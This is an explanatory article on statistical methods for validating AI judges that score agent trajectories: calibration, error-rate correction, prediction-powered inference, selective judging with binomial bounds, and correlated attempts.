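The labels from the first stage weren't completely independent either, because annotators could see the rubric the judge had written, though not its scores. They are still the better basis for a claim about agreement with people. If a team wants to use the judge to find labelling mistakes, it could give the disputed trajectories to somebody new, with the evidence for each verdict but without saying which one came from the judge. It should also recheck some trajectories on which the judge and annotators agreed.

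### Calibration in two domains

The voice-agent study by Singh and colleagues shows why a team may need to check a judge separately on each domain and each measure. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 scored 242 conversations, about half on retail orders and half on telecom problems, using the same definitions as three human annotators. The table gives average scores from the main annotator and the two judges.

| Measure | Telecom: human | Telecom: GPT-4.1 | Telecom: GPT-5 | Retail: human | Retail: GPT-4.1 | Retail: GPT-5 |
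|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn efficiency | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Safety of irreversible actions | 0.99 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.69 | 0.51 | 0.43 |
| Goal achieved despite speech-recognition errors | 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.51 | 0.46 |

The judges agreed closely with the annotator on turn efficiency but differed widely on safety, especially in telecom. Singh and colleagues attribute much of the safety disagreement to cases such as a locked SIM card, where the agent should transfer the customer to a person. The judges sometimes credited the agent for doing so and sometimes penalised it for not finishing the task. Defining success more clearly might fix this without changing the model.

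Across ten measures, the correlation between human and judge scores was 0.91 for GPT-4.1 and 0.94 for GPT-5 in retail, but only 0.30 and 0.59 in telecom. A team could perhaps correct the retail scores by rescaling them, but the telecom rubric needs more work. These correlations compare the average score on each measure, so they show only whether the measures that people scored highly also got high scores from the judge. A judge could have a high correlation and still rank individual conversations badly.

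The human scores also have problems. In one telecom setup, the three annotators counted averages of 1.3, 2.0 and 4.9 turns before the agent recovered from an error. One annotator's retail averages were identical in all three setups, and several averages for recall are above 1, which should be impossible if recall is a share. The large safety gap in telecom holds for all three annotators, but smaller differences are less reliable.

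### Six rounds of rewriting a prompt

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes an attempt to bring a code-quality judge's scores closer to its reference labels. The judge scored 54 repositories from 1 to 5, and Wahi changed its prompt over six rounds.

| Round | Prompt | Exact agreement | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Original rubric | 46.3% | 0.67 |
| 2 | Stricter definitions | 44.4% | 0.69 |
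| 3 | Score limits for memory leaks | 46.3% | 0.69 |
| 4 | Added verification steps | 44.4% | 0.65 |
| 5 | Score limits for unclosed subscriptions | 42.6% | 0.72 |
| 6 | Explanation before score | 51.9% | 0.57 |

Wahi concludes that only the last change helped, arguing that a model that gives its score first writes its explanation to justify that score. This is plausible, but round 6 matched only three more repositories than round 1, and its interval runs from about 39% to 65%. Calderon and colleagues also tested prompts that required reasoning before the label, and performance fell in 45% of cases. A team should therefore test both output orders on its own workflow.

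In the study, the judge matched far more of the scores on the 15 repositories used to adjust its prompt than on the rest. It matched 80% on those 15 and 51.9% on the full set of 54, which implies only about 41% on the other 39. Part of that drop may come from the labels, because senior engineers scored the 15 repositories and a model adjusted to match their scores labelled the other 39.

In an earlier prototype, an automated optimiser replaced the judge's rubric with a placeholder, and the judge stopped returning scores in the required format. The software recorded a 3 for every missing score. Since 3 was close to the human average, the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the system selected the broken prompt as the best. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) treats the handling of unreadable output as part of a judge's reliability, along with accuracy, bias and whether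 different judges make the same errors. A validation report should include the number of verdicts the software filled in.

### Very high agreement on a narrow benchmark

Developers of a benchmark can report agreement of 95% or more between their own judge and people, often on about 100 items. The judge in iPrefBench, for example, matched people on 95.7% of the criteria in 100 trajectories. Such results can be genuine, because the developers choose the tasks, write precise criteria for them and give the judge the evidence it needs, so it has few difficult decisions to make.

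Agreement also looks higher when it is measured per criterion rather than per trajectory. If a judge is right on 95.7% of criteria and its errors are independent, it will get all ten criteria right in only 64% of trajectories. Agreement can also be inflated if most outcomes are the same, if developers adjusted the prompt on the same items used to measure agreement, or if annotators saw the judge's answers.

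If a well-run test finds 95 agreements in 100, the 95% confidence interval for agreement is about 89% to 98%. This is good evidence that the judge can score more attempts of the same kind. It is weak evidence about the false positive rate if the sample had only ten failures, and it is not direct evidence about another workflow. WebVoyager reported 85.3% agreement and a kappa of 0.70 for its judge on 300 tasks. When Rosset and colleagues ran a GPT-4o version of this judge on their two sets of trajectories, its kappa was 0.31 on one and 0.13 on the other. The tasks, agent, annotators and underlying model had all changed, so the original result may well have been correct.

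### Checks that need few labels

Some of a judge's faults can be found without a large labelled set, most easily by running the judge several times on the same trajectories. Haldar and Hockenmaier, in *Rating Roulette*, found that language models' scores for written text varied between runs and in the worst cases were almost arbitrary. Unstable verdicts are a good reason to reject a judge, but consistency is only weak evidence in its favour. In Im's study of customer-service conversations, the judge repeated its verdict 98.2% of the time but passed most of the failures.

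A team can also edit a trajectory so that it knows what the new verdict should be. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) provides software for this. Some edits should not change the verdict, such as adding blank lines, paraphrasing, or changing a response's length but not its content. Others should reverse it. For agent transcripts, one model plans the changes, another makes them, and a third can check whether the result now breaks or satisfies the rubric. A simpler way to create a failure is to pair a recording with the instruction for a closely related task, as AgentHorizon does.

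Dev and colleagues tested four judges on 16 transcripts from AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful requests to agents, and measured how often each judge gave the intended verdict.

| Judge | Edited to break the rubric | Edited to satisfy the rubric |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.5% | 93.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 87.5% | 93.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 68.8% | 93.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87.5% | 75.0% |

Claude Opus 4.5 appears to have missed more violations and Gemini to have raised more false alarms, but each difference is only three transcripts. Dev and colleagues also changed the spacing and layout of responses from three other benchmarks. On two of them, these changes produced the judges' lowest average scores, although formatting changes like these should not count against a response's quality. A team can run the same test on its own judge in an afternoon.

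People are still needed when software edits the transcripts. Reviewers had to correct 14 of the 16 transcripts that the software edited to break the rubric, partly because the editing model's safety training interfered. Edited failures may also be easier or harder to spot than those an agent makes. The test can reveal a weakness in the judge, but its pass rate isn't an estimate of the judge's error rate in use.

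Another cheap check is to see whether several judges agree. This works well if their mistakes are independent, which they often aren't. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct answer was the majority vote of 100 people. The number of independent votes that the panel was worth is

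n_eff = k / [1 + (k − 1)φ]

where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, this is 9/4.13, or about 2.2. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise it above about 2.6.

All nine models on the panel were wrong on 51 questions. If their errors were independent, we would expect fewer than one such question. When the models agreed unanimously, they were right 90.9% of the time. The panel's majority vote was 72.0% accurate, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. On a second set of questions, the best model scored 6.5 points higher than the panel. Some of the "wrong" answers may have been reasonable, since Kohli deliberately included questions that people disagreed about.

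These were short text questions, and the evidence on agents is mixed. On AgentJudgeBench's plans of tool calls, combining six judges did no better than using the best one. In the phone tests by Wang and colleagues, GPT-5-mini and Qwen made mostly different mistakes. A team can't assume either pattern holds for its own workflow, but once it has labels it can measure how correlated its judges' mistakes are.

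Disagreement between judges is still useful for choosing which trajectories people should look at first. But if people label only those, they will never see the failures that every judge passes, so the sample should also include trajectories picked at random from those on which all the judges agree.

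## Can a judge that makes errors still give a valid success rate?

To report an agent's success rate, a team needs an accurate average over many trajectories, not a correct verdict on each one. The judge in the running example passes 41 of 100 trajectories when only 30 succeeded, so its raw pass rate is 11 percentage points too high. A team can remove this bias if it knows how often the judge makes each kind of error, but it needs human labels from the workflow to measure those error rates. Adding the judge's verdicts to those labels often improves the estimate less than the judge's accuracy suggests.

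### Correcting for known error rates

Let b be the true success rate and p the share of trajectories that the judge passes. FPR and FNR are the judge's false positive and false negative rates. The judge's passes consist of the successes it recognises and the failures it lets through:

p = b(1 − FNR) + (1 − b)FPR

Solving for b gives the *error-rate correction*:

b = (p − FPR) / (1 − FNR − FPR)

In the running example, this is (0.41 − 0.20)/(1 − 0.10 − 0.20) = 0.21/0.70 = 30%. Rogan and Gladen published the formula in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applied it to language-model judges and added a confidence interval.

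The denominator, known as Youden's J, measures how well the judge separates successes from failures. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that passes both equally often. With a J of 0.7, two agents whose true success rates are 10 points apart will have judged pass rates only 7 points apart. This judge overstates any success rate below two-thirds and understates any above it, so an agent that succeeds 80% of the time gets a judged pass rate of 76%.

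The error rates have to come from the target workflow. Suppose the team borrows a false positive rate of 10% from another workflow, where the judge was stricter. The correction then gives (0.41 − 0.10)/(1 − 0.10 − 0.10), or 39%, which is almost as wrong as the raw 41%. The team could not detect the mistake from the calculation alone.

Even rates from the right workflow are only estimates. If n_f and n_s are the numbers of labelled failures and successes, and N is the number of trajectories that only the judge has assessed, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

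[p(1 − p)/N + (1 − b)²FPR(1 − FPR)/n_f + b²FNR(1 − FNR)/n_s] / J²

Suppose the team has 1,000 judged trajectories and 100 separate labelled ones, of which 30 succeeded. The *standard error*, the square root of the variance, is then 0.058. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either way, so it runs from roughly 19% to 41%. Most of the uncertainty comes from estimating the false positive rate on only 70 failures. Judging a million trajectories instead of 1,000 would reduce the standard error only to 0.053.

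The team could instead ignore the judge and report the success rate among its 100 labelled trajectories. That estimate has a standard error of √(0.3 × 0.7/100), or 0.046, so it is more precise than the corrected one. Lee and colleagues found the same problem on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers. The correction removed most of the bias from the judges' win rates, but human labels alone would have given a lower variance for all seven judges tested. On AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark, the corrected estimate using GPT-4.1-mini had a lower variance than labels alone. If half of all attempts succeed and a judge's two error rates are equal, both must be below about 15% for the correction to beat labels alone.

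### Prediction-powered inference

*Prediction-powered inference* makes better use of the same data. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues introduced it in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) as a way to combine a small labelled sample with a machine-learning system's predictions, without assuming anything about how the system works. To estimate a success rate, it takes the judge's average verdict on the unlabelled trajectories and adds the average of the human verdict minus the judge's verdict on the labelled ones.

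Suppose the judge passes 43% of the 1,000 unlabelled trajectories. Of the 100 labelled ones, people pass 30 and the judge passes 41, so the judge's pass rate there is 11 points too high. Subtracting 11 points from 43% gives an estimated success rate of 32%. This is slightly above the 30% that people passed because the judge passes more of the unlabelled trajectories (43%) than the labelled ones (41%), which suggests that the labelled sample had slightly fewer successes than usual.

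This estimate can also be written as

estimate = h + w(p_u − p_l)

where h is the human success rate on the labelled sample, and p_u and p_l are the judge's pass rates on the unlabelled and labelled samples. The weight w is 1 in the plain method and 0 if the team uses labels alone. The error-rate correction turns out to be the same formula with a weight of 1/J, or 1.43 here. It reacts more strongly than the plain method to any difference between the two samples, including differences that are only chance.

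*PPI++* (2023) points out that the plain method can also do worse than labels alone if the predictions are poor, and chooses the weight from the data instead. With n labelled and N unlabelled trajectories, the best weight is

w = Cov(human, judge) / [(1 + n/N) Var(judge)]

The covariance in the running example is 0.147 and the judge's variance is 0.242, so the best weight is about 0.55. The table compares the methods, with standard errors calculated from the example's true error rates. The last column shows how many labels would give the same precision without a judge.

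| Method | Weight | Estimate | Standard error | Equivalent labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels alone | 0 | 30.0% | 0.046 | 100 |
| Tuned prediction-powered inference | 0.55 | 31.1% | 0.036 | 163 |
| Plain prediction-powered inference | 1 | 32.0% | 0.043 | 115 |
| Error-rate correction | 1.43 | 32.9% | 0.058 | 63 |

The order of the last two rows holds generally. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that in large samples the plain method has lower variance than the error-rate correction. It also shows that for pass-or-fail verdicts, the tuned method is equivalent to the most efficient estimator.

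In practice, the team has to estimate the weight from the same 100 labels, so the gain may be slightly smaller than the table shows. If the judge is useless, the best weight is close to zero and the estimate depends almost entirely on the labels.

### When the success rate or the agent changes

Error-rate correction is less precise, but it can be the better choice when a team improves its agent and still uses the old labels, because it can recover the new success rate if the judge's error rates haven't changed. Suppose the true success rate rises from 30% to 60%. With the same error rates, the judge now passes 62% of trajectories, and error-rate correction gives (0.62 − 0.20)/0.70, or 60%. The plain prediction-powered estimate is 62% − 11%, or 51%, and the tuned one is only about 42% because it relies more on the old labels.

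Lee and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations where they changed the labelled set's success rate and kept the judge's error rates fixed. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) reports a similar trade-off for its method of calibrating a judge's continuous scores against human labels. The method was much more precise than the error-rate correction when the labelled and unlabelled cases were alike. When the two groups' success rates differed, its estimates were off by up to 14 percentage points, while the correction's average bias stayed below 1 point.

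The weak point is the assumption that the judge's error rates stay the same for a new agent, whose mistakes can be easier or harder to spot. Fiedler (2026) tested this in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* by comparing Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on exam questions with known answers, with Mistral Large as the judge. The table shows the estimated difference in accuracy, Gemma minus Qwen, in percentage points with 95% intervals.

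| Method | Maths (true difference +0.3) | Biology (true difference +4.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) |
| Correction with shared error rates | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
| Correction with separate error rates | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) |
| Tuned prediction-powered inference | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) |

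In biology, Gemma was slightly better than Qwen, but the correction with shared error rates estimated that it was 33 points worse, with an interval that excluded any advantage for Gemma. The judge had a J of 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's, and dividing by a small J magnifies any mismatch between the shared error rates and the true ones. Measuring the rates separately for each model took twice as many labels and gave an interval too wide to be useful. Tuned prediction-powered inference correctly estimated that Gemma was better, but its interval did not contain the true difference.

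Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model under comparison, with an interval for the difference. A clear difference is a reason not to use the same error rates for both models, but sharing them may still be unsafe without one. In maths, the interval for the difference in J included zero, yet the shared correction still produced a gap between two models that were practically equal. A team comparing agents would be safer labelling a sample of each agent's trajectories.

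### Why a judge rarely replaces more than half the labels

With unlimited judge verdicts, the precision of tuned prediction-powered inference depends on the correlation ρ between the judge's verdicts and the human labels. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved that for pass-or-fail verdicts, no unbiased method can multiply the effective number of labels by more than

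1 / (1 − ρ²)

The proof assumes that the labelled and unlabelled cases are random samples from the same population, and that the method treats the judge as a black box. In the running example, ρ² is about 0.43, so the limit is 1.74. With 1,000 verdicts from the judge, 100 labels are already equivalent to 163, and further verdicts can never raise that above 174.

The paper's main theorem is that ρ² is at most 0.5 if the judge agrees with the human labels at least half the time but no more often than the agent succeeds. The judge can therefore at best double the effective number of labels.

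To see why, suppose an agent fails 10 of 100 tasks and the judge makes 10 errors. The judge's verdicts are most informative if it rejects all 10 failures along with 10 successes. The failures are then all in a group of 20. With enough cheap verdicts, you can measure the size of that group very precisely, but you need human labels to find out what share of it really failed. The limit in this case is 1.8, and it is lower if the judge misses some of the failures instead.

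The running example doesn't meet the theorem's condition, since the judge agrees with people 83% of the time and the agent succeeds only 30% of the time. The limit is still below 2, because a judge with these error rates can't have a ρ² above 0.5, whatever the agent's success rate. If the agent succeeded 90% of the time, agreement would be 89%, so the theorem would apply, and the limit would be 1.45.

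The same limit applies to agents that rarely succeed, because swapping "success" and "failure" doesn't change the correlation. For an agent that succeeds 5% of the time, this judge's errors outnumber the agent's successes about four to one, and 100 labels could be worth at most 115.

Dorner and colleagues tested the limit using exam questions from MMLU and chatbot comparisons from MT-Bench. With pass-or-fail verdicts, the gain exceeded a factor of two only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Using the judge's probabilities instead of its verdicts increased the gain a little. The gain was then slightly above two when Llama 3.1 405B judged the somewhat weaker Llama 3 70B, but not when it judged the stronger Claude 3.5.

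They also proved that high agreement doesn't guarantee any gain. Suppose an agent succeeds 95% of the time, and a judge rejects 5% of attempts at random. The judge's raw pass rate matches the agent's success rate, and it agrees with people 90.5% of the time, but its verdicts carry no information about which attempts failed. A team that didn't already know the two rates matched would need as many labels as without the judge.

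The limit is higher when judging is much easier than doing the task. If the judge's error rate is ε times the agent's failure rate, the maximum gain rises to 2/ε. With a judge that errs a quarter as often as the agent fails, 100 labels could in principle be as useful as 800.

Some agent judges may be that accurate. *APEX-Agents* (2026), a benchmark of 480 tasks, gives its judge the agent's output, a log of the changes the agent made and one criterion at a time. Tested against 747 human labels, the judge failed 1.9% of the outputs that met a criterion and passed 1.3% of those that didn't. If 30% of criteria were truly met, 100 human labels combined with this judge's verdicts could give as precise an estimate as about 1,400 human labels alone. But these verdicts are on single criteria and the labels cover only 60 tasks, so the gain for whole trajectories could be much smaller.

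### Testing whether failures are rare enough

Sometimes a team only needs to show that an agent's failure rate is below a limit. For this case, the test by Feng and colleagues in *Noisy but Valid* translates the limit into a rejection rate for the judge.

Suppose the limit on the failure rate is 25%, and the judge still rejects 80% of failures and 10% of successes. An agent exactly at the limit would have 27.5% of its attempts rejected (0.25 × 80% + 0.75 × 10%). The team can conclude that the agent meets the limit only if the judge rejects fewer than 27.5%, by a margin large enough to cover chance variation in the judged sample and uncertainty about both error rates.

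With 10,000 judged trajectories and 100 labelled ones, 20 of them failures, the standard error is

√(0.275 × 0.725/10,000 + 0.25² × 0.8 × 0.2/20 + 0.75² × 0.1 × 0.9/80) ≈ 0.034

For a 5% risk of approving an agent at the limit, the threshold for the judge's rejection rate is 27.5% − 1.645 × 3.4%, or 21.9%. Corrected for the judge's errors, this rejection rate corresponds to a failure rate of 17%. An agent that really fails 20% of the time meets the limit but would probably not pass.

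If the team knew the judge's error rates exactly, an agent could pass with an estimated failure rate of almost 24%. Feng and colleagues prove that a test using estimated error rates always has less power than one using the true rates, and they call the difference in performance the "oracle gap". Here, the labels alone would give almost the same limit as the judge does, since a standard binomial test would approve an agent with at most 17 failures in 100. The judge's 10,000 verdicts therefore add almost nothing. A judge that rejected 95% of failures and 5% of successes would raise the limit to about 21%.

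The experiments covered toxic comments and the safety of chatbot answers. The test did better than labels alone when the judge was good, but tests using prediction-powered inference usually had more power. The advantage of Feng and colleagues' method is that it shows which of the judge's error rates limits the result. According to the abstract, the 5% risk holds in finite samples, but the theorem adds error terms that vanish only as the samples grow. With only a few labelled failures, the real risk could be noticeably higher than 5%.

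### How many labels a panel of judges needs

Combining several judges might raise the correlation with human labels, but a team has to learn from labels how to combine them. The most flexible method is a table that gives an estimated success rate for every possible pattern of verdicts, such as "judges 1 and 3 pass, the rest fail". Seven pass-or-fail judges can produce 2⁷, or 128, patterns, so 100 labels would not provide even one case per pattern. A weighted sum of the verdicts requires estimating only about one number per judge, but it misses cases where the significance of one judge's verdict depends on what the others decided.

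*A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels* (Zhu, Xie and Rao, 2026) compared the two approaches using seven judges, four datasets and between 20 and 800 labels for fitting. The simpler methods had a lower error in 16 of the 20 combinations of dataset and label budget, and clearly lower in 11 of those 16, though many of the margins were small. The best tables used only some of the judges, because each additional judge spread the labels over more patterns.

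The table can be more accurate than the simpler methods when the interactions between judges are strong enough. In an artificial dataset where the answer depended on the joint pattern of six judges, the table's mean squared error fell from 0.224 with 16 labels to 0.061 once the labels covered every pattern. The simpler methods could not represent that pattern. The four real datasets showed little sign of such interactions.

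Zhu and colleagues suggest, as a default, using a quarter of the labels to decide which judges to try first, half to fit the combination and a quarter to choose between the candidates. With 100 labels, that leaves 50 for fitting, which favours a simple method.

*Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) recommends keeping weak judges if there are at least 30 labels for calibration. Keeping every judge and calibrating the combination usually gave better probability estimates than keeping only the most accurate ones. The exceptions were judges whose output was mostly unreadable or whose verdicts were reliably worse than chance. This is compatible with the other study's results, because a simple method can give a weak judge a small weight without a label for every pattern.

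Neither study tested agent trajectories. Calibration also can't supply information that the judges lack, and adding another judge helps less when the judges make correlated errors like those Kohli measured.

### What these methods assume

All these methods need labelled trajectories that represent the ones the judge assesses alone, or at least the judge must have the same error rates on both sets. If the team chose the labelled cases in some other way, it has to weight them. *ScopeBench* (2026), which tests whether agents stay within the limits set for a task, labelled 50 trajectories in which the judge had found a violation and 50 in which it had not. The judge had wrongly flagged 14 of the 64 clean trajectories, so it seemed to clear only 78% of them. After weighting to match how often the judge gave each verdict, this estimate rose to 90.5%.

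The human labels also have to be correct. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) notes that error rates measured against imperfect labels show how often the judge disagrees with the labeller, not how often it is wrong. Suppose people mislabel 5% of trajectories in the running example, independently of the judge. The judge's measured false negative rate rises from 10% to about 18%, and the corrected success rate becomes 32% instead of 30%. If the team knows how often its labellers err, and their errors are independent of the judge's, it can correct for the labelling errors too. That independence is doubtful when the same plausible-looking work fools both people and the judge.

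The labels must also be separate from those the team used to adjust the judge. Otherwise, as *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) warns, the confidence intervals will be too narrow. The standard errors above treat trajectories as independent, so a team with repeated attempts at the same tasks should group the attempts by task when it calculates uncertainty.

Even when all these assumptions hold, the estimate describes only the average. It may be right for returns and exchanges together but wrong for exchanges alone. Correcting the average also doesn't make any single verdict more reliable. If a judge chose every verdict by coin toss, tuned prediction-powered inference would give those verdicts almost no weight and still produce a valid interval from the labels. In the running example, the corrected success rate is exactly right, but 14 of the judge's 41 passes are failures,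 and the correction doesn't show which ones.

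## Can a guarantee be attached to individual verdicts?

A team can put a limit on how often a judge is wrong by letting it decide only the clear cases. In *selective judging*, the judge gives each trajectory a score, decides alone when the score is extreme enough, and passes the rest to a person. The limit applies to the verdicts the judge gives alone as a group, not to any particular verdict.

Gan and colleagues set this up with two thresholds. The judge rejects a trajectory as a failure if its score is at or below θ_rej, and releases it as a success if its score is at or above θ_rel. The share of trajectories it decides is its *coverage*. Rejections and releases have separate error rates:

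rejection error = P(success | s(x) ≤ θ_rej)

release error = P(failure | s(x) ≥ θ_rel)

These are shares of the judge's verdicts, unlike the false negative and false positive rates. In the running example, the rejection error is 5% (3 of 59) and the release error is 34% (14 of 41). A team that could tolerate a 10% error rate might leave the rejections to this judge, but people would have to check the passes.

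### How many cases a bound needs

A 5% error rate in a sample doesn't establish that the true rate is below 10%. If k of n decided cases are wrong, the usual upper limit is the Clopper–Pearson bound. At 95% confidence, it is the error rate R at which k or fewer errors would have a probability of only 5%:

Σ C(n, i) Rⁱ (1 − R)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.05, summing over i from 0 to k

With no errors, this reduces to (1 − R)ⁿ = 0.05. R is 10.1% for 28 cases and 9.8% for 29, so a team needs at least 29 error-free cases to support a 10% budget. Each error raises the number of cases needed by about 15.

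| Errors found | Decided cases needed for a 10% budget |
|---|---|
| 0 | 29 |
| 1 | 46 |
| 2 | 61 |
| 3 | 76 |

With 3 errors in 59 rejections, the limit is 12.6%, so the team in the running example can't yet claim an error rate of at most 10%. It could label more trajectories, or lower the threshold until the judge rejects, say, 46 trajectories and is wrong about only one. Stricter budgets need far more labels. A budget of 1% takes 299 cases with no errors, the number that *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates for tests of harmful behaviour.

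The judge's overall error rate also limits coverage. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, shows that if a system is wrong on a share e of all cases and the budget α is smaller than e, it must pass on at least

(e − α) / (1 − α)

of the cases. This minimum assumes ideal scores, so that people receive only the cases the judge would have got wrong. GPT-4.1 mini, the judge in Im's study of customer-service conversations, was wrong about 42% of the time. To meet a 10% budget, it would have to leave at least 35% of conversations to people, and its real scores would probably require many more.

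### Choosing a threshold without fooling oneself

A team usually doesn't know in advance which threshold to use. If it tries forty and keeps the one that looks best, it may pick one that did well by chance. The Bonferroni correction guards against this by dividing the permitted 5% risk among the forty tests, but each test then needs at least 64 error-free cases instead of 29.

Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, use a cheaper method called fixed-sequence testing. Their judges compare two summaries or two chatbot answers, and an error is a disagreement with the human choice. The procedure has five steps:

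1. People label a calibration set. The main experiments used 500 pairs.
2. The judge gives a preference and a confidence for each pair. To estimate confidence, the researchers prompt the model five times, each time with five examples of choices by a different human annotator, and average the probabilities. They call this "Simulated Annotators".
3. Starting from a very strict threshold, such as 0.999, they count the pairs the judge would decide and its disagreements with people.
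4. They calculate the binomial upper limit on the disagreement rate. If it is within the budget, they lower the threshold and test again. They stop at the first failure and keep the last threshold that passed.
5. On new pairs, the judge decides only when its confidence reaches that threshold. Otherwise a stronger model with its own threshold takes over, and the system abstains if the strongest model is also unsure.

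Because the procedure stops at the first failure, it doesn't need to correct for multiple tests. Suppose 0.96 is the first threshold in the sequence whose true error rate is over the budget. The procedure can end at an unsafe threshold only if 0.96 passes its test, which happens with probability at most equal to the permitted risk. Kotte points out that this argument works even if error doesn't vary consistently with confidence. A poorly ordered score mainly reduces coverage, because one early failure ends the search.

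Jung and colleagues repeated the experiment on 1,000 random splits of the data, allowing a 10% risk of missing the target. On summaries, with a target of 90% agreement, their system decided 55.7% of pairs and met the target in 90.8% of runs. Trusting GPT-4's stated confidence, with a threshold of 0.9, decided 89.6% of pairs but met the target in only 42.0% of runs. Choosing GPT-4's threshold from the observed error rate, without the binomial limit, decided 57.7% of pairs and met the target in 47.5% of runs. Allowing for chance therefore reduced coverage only slightly and met the target far more often.

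The elaborate confidence estimate contributed less. On chatbot answers, using one simulated annotator instead of five reduced coverage only from 63.2% to 60.9%. It also cut the cost from 2.8 times to about two-thirds of the cost of judging every pair once with GPT-4.

### Later refinements

Three papers from 2026 extend this approach, and a fourth applies the idea of escalation to cutting costs. *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* (Jin, Tao and colleagues, 2026) found that agreement with people did not always rise with Simulated Annotators' confidence. Jin, Tao and colleagues trained a small network to rank cases the judge gets right above cases it gets wrong. With one sequence of judges, this raised the share of runs that met a target of 85% agreement on all four datasets, to 94.8%, 92.7%, 79.2% and 51.6%. The last two are well below the guaranteed 90%, and with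 another sequence of judges all four were below it. Chance variation in the test samples may account for some of the shortfall, but a success rate near one half is a strong reason to check a system built on the theorem before relying on the guarantee.

The basic method chooses between two answers. In *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) extend it to picking the best of 5, 10 or 20, which could also help choose among several attempts at one task. They first use conformal prediction, which relies on the exchangeability assumption, to make a shortlist. For each labelled case, they record where the judge ranked the answer people preferred. With 99 labelled cases and a permitted miss rate of 10%, they take the 90th smallest of these ranks. If it is 3, a shortlist of the judge's top three will contain the preferred answer at least 90% of the time.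 A second threshold determines whether the judge picks one answer from the shortlist or abstains.

With ten candidate summaries and a target of 81% agreement, the two stages raised the coverage of a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model from 50% to 64% and its share of successful runs from 72.6% to 95.8%. The guarantee for the final choice also assumes that the shortlist misses the preferred answer less often when the judge is more confident. The researchers support this assumption with experiments, but it does not follow from exchangeability.

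Another option is to give an unsure judge more evidence before passing the case to a person. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026), the judge first assesses a factual answer from memory. If its confidence doesn't meet a threshold, it searches the web and tries again with a second threshold. The proof covers any pair of thresholds fixed in advance, but the main procedure searches many pairs and keeps the one with the highest coverage. The paper therefore also reports a stricter version with a Bonferroni correction, which is safer to rely on.

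Escalating to a stronger model instead of a person saves money but gives a weaker guarantee. In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) used JEV, a cheap service that returns only a verdict and its probabilities, to judge the pairs it was confident about, and sent the other 31% to GPT-6. The combination was 0.9 percentage points more accurate than GPT-6 alone on 1,610 pairs, at 41% of the cost. But if both models make the same confident mistake, no one will catch it. JEV's confidence was also less informative when the wrong answer was written more elaborately.

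None of these tests used agent trajectories. More importantly, the binomial limit assumes that the labelled cases are independent, and agents' attempts often aren't.

### Why 520 attempts can count as 30

Evaluations of agents often include many attempts at each task. Most attempts succeed if the task is easy, and all fail if it is impossible. The *intraclass correlation*, ρ, is the share of the variation in outcomes that comes from differences between tasks (*Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, 2025). It is 0 if attempts at the same task are no more alike than attempts at different ones, and 1 if every task either always succeeds or always fails.

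The effective number of attempts follows the same formula as Kohli's effective number of judges. With n attempts in total and m at each task, it is roughly

n_eff = n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

The denominator is the *design effect*. Gan and colleagues' test set has 520 terminal sessions, in which agents work by typing commands. With 40 attempts at each of 13 tasks and a correlation of 0.43, the design effect is about 17.6 and the effective sample is about 30. Learning much more requires adding tasks, because with more attempts at the same 13 the effective sample could never exceed 13/0.43, or about 30.

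Other evaluations have found similar correlations. The correlation was 0.48 in a pilot for *ClawsBench* (2026), which tests agents on office work, and ranged from 0.25 to 0.81 across the six larger test sets in the study by Gan and colleagues. *Evaluating Local Language Model Agents for Data Engineering* (2026) reports that intervals calculated as if attempts were independent were about 1.5 times too narrow.

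The effective sample is only a rough guide to how well a team can measure its judge, because it reflects how similar the agents' outcomes are, while a bound on the judge depends on how similar the judge's errors are. A judge could make scattered mistakes on tasks where the outcomes are nearly uniform, or the reverse.

### A certificate that claimed 98%

Gan and colleagues showed what can go wrong using 512 attempts at 32 small web tasks from MiniWoB++, with a correlation of 0.80. They calculated a binomial certificate that treated all the attempts as independent. With an error budget of 20%, it allowed the judge to reject 98% of the trajectories without human review. They then drew 32 tasks at random with replacement, so that some appeared several times and others not at all, and recalculated the error rate at the same threshold. Across 3,000 resamples, the error rate exceeded the budget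 17.5% of the time, although the certificate guaranteed at most 5%. With a 10% budget, it did so 6.9% of the time.

The 98% is less impressive than it seems, because only 16% of these attempts succeeded. A judge that rejected all of them without reading any would have been wrong on 16% of them, which is within the error budget.

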